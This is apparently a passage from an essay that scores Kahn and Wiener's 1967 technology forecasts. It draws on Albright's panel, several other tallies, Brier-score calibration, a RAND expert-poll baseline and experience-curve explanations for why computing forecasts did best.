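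The gaps between the odds for each step are harder to defend. Kahn and Wiener considered a permanent installation on the Moon very likely, gave a substantial one roughly even odds, and thought substantial bases or colonies might never happen. An "installation" differs little from a "base", so the drop from even odds to disbelief rests almost entirely on the word "colonies". The steps also depend on one another, and nobody has yet built even a small permanent installation on the Moon. The lunar part of item 51 and the Moon installations on the less likely list therefore both failed to appear, while Kahn and Wiener were right not to expect lunar colonies by 2000.

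The entries on hibernation and suspended animation overlap. Item 35 on the list of one hundred covers hibernation for months to years, and item 8 on the less likely list covers suspended animation for years or centuries, so a sleep of three years could count as either. Kahn and Wiener may have meant that hibernation slows the body while suspended animation stops it, but they did not say so.

Kahn sounded bolder about length of life in the lecture than in the book. He told his audience that many scientists were speculating that somebody already born might live for centuries, which would be a far-out development by his own classification. The longest verified human life is still that of Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who died in 1997 at 122. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls. Most scientists condemned the work, which did change human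 heredity but fell far short of almost complete control over it.

The electricity items are the only ones on either list with a price. A mill is a tenth of a cent, so the less likely target of 0.3 mill per kilowatt hour is 0.03 cents, and the far-out target of 0.03 mill is 0.003 cents. A household that used 10,000 kilowatt hours a year would pay $3 at the first price and 30 cents at the second. American households in 1967 paid a little over 2 cents per kilowatt hour, so even the less likely item required prices to fall by more than 98 per cent.

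Consumer prices have risen about tenfold since then, so the less likely target is about 0.3 cents in today's money. American households now pay close to 18 cents. Wholesale prices in some places drop below zero on sunny or windy days, when supply exceeds demand, but Kahn and Wiener were surely thinking of electricity that was always this cheap.

### Where the less likely items stand in late 2026

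Kahn and Wiener did not define "true" artificial intelligence, and people in the 1960s used several standards. Burck (1964), in *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, described the goal of the research as programs that make a computer behave in ways people would call intelligent in a human. *Human Enhancement Beyond the Machine Age* sets a higher standard: pattern recognition, problem solving, "creative" thought, and self-improvement through some understanding of the machine's own methods. The computer scientist Herbert Simon went further, promising machines capable of "any work that a man can do" by 1985, according to American Heritage (2001). Compared with such claims, even odds of true artificial intelligence by 2000 were cautious. Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* cites a report that John McCarthy founded Stanford's project in 1963 hoping to build a fully intelligent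 machine within a decade. It also describes a belief among early researchers that a machine that mastered chess would have reached the core of human intellect. By that test the item came true in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, but few people now accept the test.

Today's systems easily meet Burck's standard. They also meet most of the more demanding definition, since they recognise patterns, solve open problems in mathematics and write much of the code for their successors, although people still direct the work of improving them. They do not yet meet Simon's standard, because they cannot do much physical work and still fail at many paid office jobs. Item 76 of the hundred is much easier to judge, because computers now translate, teach, search the literature and help with diagnosis and design, and many people use them as a general intellectual collaborator. Kahn and Wiener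 put nothing about machine thinking on the far-out list, although the British statistician I. J. Good had written in 1965 about machines that would far surpass every human intellect.

Fusion experiments have produced more energy than it took to start the reaction, but no one has yet built a fusion power station. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California fired 2.05 megajoules of laser energy at a fuel capsule and got 3.15 megajoules back. The lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid, and the burst lasted a tiny fraction of a second, so the fusion was neither practical nor sustained. Producing neutrons alone would also satisfy item 2, and that is easier. Companies already sell machines that fuse heavy forms of hydrogen to make neutrons for inspecting materials. But simple devices of this kind existed before 1967, so Kahn and Wiener presumably had something larger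 in mind.

No one has yet made a useful room-temperature superconductor, a material that would carry electricity without resistance and without cooling. In 2019 two groups reported superconductivity in a compound of lanthanum and hydrogen at temperatures between about −23 and −13 °C, but only under more than a million times atmospheric pressure. *Nature* later retracted two papers from a University of Rochester group that claimed room-temperature superconductivity, and laboratories around the world failed to confirm a Korean team's 2023 claim that a material called LK-99 was a room-temperature superconductor.

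Item 12 on the less likely list is greater mental capacity, but work on connecting brains to computers has mostly gone into restoring abilities that people have lost. In 2024 researchers at the University of California, Davis, reported an implant that turned a paralysed man's attempts to speak into words with about 97 per cent accuracy. The closest result to augmentation came in 2018, when American researchers recorded activity in epilepsy patients' brains and played similar patterns back through electrodes. The patients' scores on a memory test rose by roughly a third. Kahn had expected brain stimulation to be used for pleasure. He described rats that preferred electrical stimulation of the brain to food, water, sex and rest, and offered to bet that some of his listeners might one day have about ten pleasure centres wired to a console on the chest.

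The part of item 22 about conception in a laboratory has come true. The first baby conceived this way was born in England in 1978, and doctors have since used the technique for millions of births. Nurturing a fetus outside the body is much harder, and nobody has yet taken a mammal from conception to birth without a womb. In 2017 a team in Philadelphia kept premature lambs alive for up to four weeks in fluid-filled bags, and in 2021 researchers in Israel grew mouse embryos outside the womb for about six days, nearly a third of a mouse pregnancy.

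Automated highways (item 15) arrived in a form that Kahn and Wiener probably did not expect. Engineers at the time planned to build much of the guidance into the road. An American consortium demonstrated this near San Diego in 1997 with cars that followed magnets buried in the surface, but the federal government soon dropped the programme. Waymo, a sister company of Google, put the automation into the car instead. It opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and began carrying passengers on ordinary freeways in 2025. A strict scorer would still mark the item wrong, because the highway itself is no more automated than it was in 1967.

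## How many forecasts came true, and why computing did best

Richard Albright's 2002 study, *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, is the most thorough scoring of the hundred items, which it sorts into nine fields. Eight panellists from industry and universities independently rated each item on a five-point scale. Predictions that had come true received a 1 ("Bingo") if they were remarkable and a 2 ("Okay") if they were good. The rest received a 3 ("Not Yet"), a 4 ("Oops", meaning just wrong) or a 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"). Albright averaged the ratings and counted an item as a hit if its average was 2 or lower. Muehlhauser reports that about 45 per cent of the items were hits.

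This scale combines whether a forecast came true with how impressive it was. If seven panellists rated an item "Okay" and one rated it "Not Yet", the average would be 2.125, a miss, although seven of the eight thought the innovation had arrived. Four ratings of "Bingo" and four of "Not Yet" would average exactly 2, a hit, although half the panel thought the innovation had not arrived. Because the rule penalises safe forecasts, 45 per cent may slightly understate how many items came true.

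Albright found that about 80 per cent of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct. In each of Albright's other eight fields, 50 per cent or less were correct. These fields were infrastructure and transportation, health and humans, materials, defense, aerospace, biotechnology and agriculture, environment, and lifestyle. If computers and communication made up 15 to 25 of the hundred forecasts, which is only a guess, then between 33 and 39 per cent of the rest were correct.

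The panel gave its best ratings to cheap, high-capacity communication (item 71), pervasive business use of computers (74), satellite broadcasts direct to homes (82) and multiple applications of lasers (1). It gave its four worst ratings to human hibernation for months or years (35), nuclear explosives for mining and power (27), cheap missile defence (79) and hibernation for hours or days (19). The low rating for item 27 suggests that the panellists required practical adoption for a good rating, since American nuclear tests had arguably met the item's literal wording by 1962.

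Panellists differed greatly in how many items they thought had come true. They agreed most on plainly worded items, such as satellite broadcasting, and least on ambiguous ones, such as new techniques for keeping fit (66).

### Five counts of the same list

Several other people have scored the hundred forecasts. Andy Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston who had worked with Albright, graded them after rereading Albright's article, and tried to be strict. Leonard Richardson also went through the list, as did Kalevi Rantanen, a Finnish engineer and science journalist. The economist Paul Krugman gave a rough count in a 1998 article, which Digitopoly's *Can economists forecast technological progress?* quotes at length.

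| Scorer | Hits among the hundred | Partial hits or near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hines | 49 | 25 |
| Albright's panel | About 45 | No separate count |
| Krugman | About a third | No separate count |
| Richardson | 27 | 21 |
| Rantanen | About 20 | Unclear cases left among the other 80 |

Item 1, on lasers, shows how scorers can reach such different totals from the same evidence. Albright's panel put it among the four best forecasts. Rantanen did not count it as a success, because people used lasers less than Kahn and Wiener had predicted. Digitopoly goes further than the panel and gives Kahn some credit for predicting the internet, since lasers made fibre-optic communication possible. The item lists uses from measuring and welding to power transmission and weapons, so the result depends on whether a scorer requires all of them or only several.

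Rantanen's total is low partly because he did not count unclear outcomes as successes. He also complained that Kahn and Wiener had missed personal computers, which is hard to reconcile with the home computer in item 84. A generous scorer who included Hines's near misses could count well over 50 successes, but nobody counted as many as 50 clear hits.

### How overconfident were Kahn and Wiener?

Kahn and Wiener said they agreed with 90 to 95 per cent of the optimistic opinions. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the hundred forecasts to come true, and concludes that they were hugely overconfident. By comparison, untrained people who say they are 90 per cent sure of their answers to fairly hard general knowledge questions are right about 70 to 80 per cent of the time.

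Muehlhauser also considers a milder reading, in which Kahn and Wiener agreed only that 90 to 95 of the items had "a great likelihood" of success, meaning a probability between 65 and 90 per cent. He finds this less convincing because of the odds on the less likely list. The milder reading fits the grammar better, since someone can agree that an event is likely without being 95 per cent sure of it, but the forecasts still fall short under it.

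The Brier score makes this easy to check. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose Kahn and Wiener gave every item a probability of 0.925, the middle of their range, and 45 came true:

0.45 × (1 − 0.925)² + 0.55 × (0 − 0.925)² ≈ 0.47

Someone who knew nothing and gave every item a 50 per cent chance would have scored 0.25. On the milder reading, giving every item a probability of 0.65 scores about 0.29, which is worse. With 45 hits, any single probability above 0.5 would do worse than 0.25.

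If all of Hines's near misses counted as hits, the total would be 74 and the score at a confidence of 0.925 would fall to about 0.23, only a little better than guessing. The computing forecasts did better. At the same confidence they score about 0.18, because 80 per cent of them were correct, although Kahn and Wiener were too sure of themselves even there.

### RAND's expert poll as a baseline

Muehlhauser points out that a hit rate means little without a baseline, such as a poll of experts from the same period on the same hundred items. Nobody took such a poll. Other collections of forecasts suggest that 45 per cent was not a bad result. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that less than half of a set of American predictions had come true or were coming true, and that experts did about as well as anyone else. Rantanen cites two Japanese government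 forecasts from the 1970s, in which 26 and 21 per cent of the topics had come about.

The nearest thing to a contemporary baseline is the RAND study that the Commission on the Year 2000 sent to its members. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes four rounds of questionnaires, about two months apart, on six subjects. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people and received answers from 82, roughly half of them RAND staff or consultants. For many developments, the experts named the year by which they thought the chance of success would reach 50 per cent. Several of the questions resemble items on Kahn and Wiener's list.

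| Item in the hundred | RAND's nearest question | Median year for even odds | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better birth control (38) | Simple, cheap fertility control | 1970 | 1970–1983 |
| Better weather forecasts (7) | Reliable weather forecasts | 1975 | 1972–1988 |
| Automation in management (28) | Widespread automatic decisions in planning | 1979 | 1977–1997 |
| Drugs for mood and personality (39) | Widely accepted personality-control drugs | 1983 | 1980–2000 |
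| Some control of weather or climate (31) | Limited control of regional weather | 1990 | 1987–2000 |
| Fewer hereditary defects (13) | Correcting some defects by changing genes | 2000 | 1990–2010 |

Even odds are much weaker than "very likely", but Gordon and Helmer also asked some of the experts for the year by which they were 90 per cent confident a development would happen. That year was typically 1.8 times as far away as the year for even odds. In 1964, the year 2000 was 36 years away, so a development that the experts thought 90 per cent likely by then would have reached even odds in about 20 years, by 1984.

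By this rough conversion, the experts would have agreed with Kahn and Wiener about birth control and weather forecasts but not about weather control, and they gave the correction of hereditary defects only an even chance by 2000. But they shared Kahn and Wiener's overconfidence in some of the list's worst forecasts. Gordon and Helmer's picture of 1984, based on the median answers, includes a permanent base on the Moon (part of item 51) and quite effective defences against long-range missiles (item 79).

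The experts were much more sceptical than Kahn and Wiener about brain technology. Their median year for education by recording information directly on the brain was 2600, whereas Kahn and Wiener gave direct input into human memory roughly even odds by 2000. The experts placed long comas as a way of travelling into the future even later. Yet they expected general immunisation against bacterial and viral diseases by 1994, while Kahn and Wiener put something very similar on the far-out list.

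The RAND poll was no more accurate overall than *The Year 2000*. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked 61 of the poll's forecasts and counted 11 successes, or 18 per cent (the printed figure of 16.4 per cent does not match the count). Mullins counted 12 successes out of 32 for *The Year 2000*, or 37.5 per cent, but drew those forecasts from the whole book, which covers much besides technology. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to RAND, because a forecast with its own date is harder to get right than one with a distant deadline. Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, reviewed the poll for RAND and found that many of its predictions seemed to have come true, including artificial organs and automatic translation, but did not require them to have done so by the dates forecast.

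### Why computing did best

Albright argues that the computing and communication forecasts did best because the costs of the underlying technologies were already falling steadily in 1967, while their capabilities rose. Kahn and Wiener could therefore forecast new uses without foreseeing a new scientific discovery. Falling costs also let more people experiment and contribute improvements, which lowered costs further.

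The best-known of these trends is Moore's law. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and he later revised the period to two years. At the revised rate, the number would grow by a factor of more than 90,000 between 1967 and 2000. Most of the computing items needed only machines and connections that were much cheaper than those of 1967. Lower prices would not have been enough for hibernation, which needed a way to cool a healthy person and revive them safely.

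Later evidence supports the difference between fields. For *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) asked ten senior army scientists to assess 81 forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020. Forecasts about sensing, command and electronic warfare had an average accuracy of 0.87, against 0.65 for weapons, protection and vehicles, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce. Both figures are high, partly because a technology counted once someone had demonstrated a working system, even if no army had adopted it. Albright's panel seems to have applied a stricter standard. The result supports the pattern Albright found more than his explanation of it, because Kott and Perconti left open why information technologies did better.

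Mullins's results bear more directly on the explanation. Forecasts from quantitative trends succeeded 48 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for expert opinion. But half of the successful quantitative forecasts came from a single NASA report. Without it, the rate drops below 40 per cent, about the same as for forecasts from computer models. The expert group consists almost entirely of the RAND poll, so the comparison is between a few documents as much as between methods.

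Better support comes from research on experience curves, which track how a technology's unit cost falls as its cumulative production grows. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright described how cost falls by about the same percentage each time total production doubles. In 2013 Béla Nagy and colleagues tested several rules for forecasting costs on 62 technologies. Wright's rule was the most accurate, and a rule that costs fall by a constant percentage each year did nearly as well. Lafond's *Forecasting Technological Progress* brings together a decade of later work on statistical models of these curves.

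Experience curves also help answer an obvious objection to Albright, that he knew which trends had lasted. Aircraft had also been getting faster for decades by 1967, and item 5 includes giant supersonic jets. But apart from a handful of Concordes, airliners in 2000 flew no faster than those of 1967. Manufacturers built only twenty Concordes, a little over four doublings from the first. If each doubling cut costs by 20 per cent, the last would have cost almost 40 per cent as much as the first. A component whose production grows a millionfold goes through twenty doublings, and at the same rate its cost falls by about 99 per cent. Rapid improvement is therefore more likely to continue in small things that factories make in huge numbers than in large things they make in dozens.

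Forecasters can use a cost curve only for a technology they already track. The price of solar panels has fallen by roughly a fifth with each doubling of production since the 1970s, yet Kahn and Wiener left solar cells out of their examples of new power sources in item 9. In 1967 almost nobody except satellite builders bought solar cells, so there was little trend to see.

### Krugman's and Schnaars's criticisms

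Krugman wrote in a 1998 article that he could not think of "a single important technological development since 1967" that was missing from the list. But he complained that Kahn and Wiener had expected too much, since about two-thirds of the items had not happened, including radical new power sources and much cheaper construction. He added that most of those that had happened involved information processing.

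The praise is slightly too generous, because nothing on the list clearly describes CT and MRI scanners or satellite navigation. A list of a hundred broad areas should also cover most of what happens. Albright's method cannot detect omissions, because it scores only what Kahn and Wiener listed. Kott and Perconti admit the same gap in their study, and consider failing to foresee a technology just as serious as forecasting one that never arrives.

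In the same article, Krugman made the opposite mistake from Kahn and Wiener when he predicted that by 2005 the internet would clearly have had no more effect on the economy than the fax machine. He later conceded in an interview, which Econlib quotes, that he had "greatly underestimated the economic impact" of information technology. His error weakens his case against the list, because a simple count of correct forecasts gives the spread of business computers no more weight than artificial moons, even though the computing items turned out to matter a great deal.

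Krugman still held to his verdict on the list in *'Futurism' is in the past*, a 2016 review of a book by the economist Robert Gordon. He wrote that Kahn and Wiener "were mostly wrong" and that life had changed less since 1970 than almost anyone had expected. Every count in the table above agrees with the first claim. Whether life changed less than expected depends on how one compares the internet with electricity and plumbing, and scoring the hundred items cannot settle that.

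*Back to the future again* (Management Today, 1989) reviews *Megamistakes*, a book by Steven Schnaars, a marketing professor in New York. According to the review, Schnaars thought that forecasters extrapolated past trends far too optimistically and that experts in the 1960s could not escape the era's enthusiasm for technology. He estimated that less than a quarter of predicted growth markets ever appear. His criticism seems to contradict Albright's advice to look for trends, but a measured fall in the price of a component is much better evidence than general excitement about progress. Even then, a lower price does not guarantee that people will want the product.

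The reviewer made a similar point about item 20, cheap one-off products through computer analysis and automated production. By 1989 the world had perhaps 300 flexible manufacturing systems, and almost none made consumer goods. But Management Today also credited Kahn with forecasts about security and policing, including electronic bracelets that confined offenders to their homes, which is close to item 91, punishment without prisons.

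### Items that arrived after 2000

Some of the failed forecasts came true after 2000. One was item 68, recoverable boosters for economic space launching. NASA began recovering the Space Shuttle's solid-fuel boosters from the sea in 1981, but the Shuttle never made launches cheap. In December 2015 SpaceX landed the first stage of a Falcon 9 rocket after an orbital launch, and in March 2017 it flew a used one. By the end of 2025 one booster had flown more than thirty times. RAND's experts had correctly expected a reusable booster to come before a permanent base on the Moon.

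Item 16, relatively effective control of appetite and weight, looked like a poor forecast in 2000, but few people would now deny that such control exists. Fenfluramine, one of the two drugs in the popular combination fen-phen, had left the American market in 1997 because it damaged heart valves. In June 2021 American regulators approved semaglutide for weight loss. In a trial of 1,961 adults, those who took it lost an average of 14.9 per cent of their body weight in 68 weeks, compared with 2.4 per cent for those on a placebo.

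Both forecasts were still wrong because they included a deadline. Kahn and Wiener allowed thirty-three years, and the innovations took about forty-eight and fifty-four. But predicting a booster landing fifteen years too early is a different kind of error from predicting an artificial moon that nobody has built. Albright's panel could record the difference by choosing "Not Yet" over "Oops", although neither rating counted as a hit.

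Item 79, "inexpensive" and reasonably effective ground-based missile defence, was one of the panel's four worst items, but even it has come partly true. In April 2024 Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel. Many failed on their own, and Israel and its allies shot down most of the rest. The defence was reasonably effective, at least against medium-range missiles, but it was not inexpensive, because the interceptors cost millions of dollars each.
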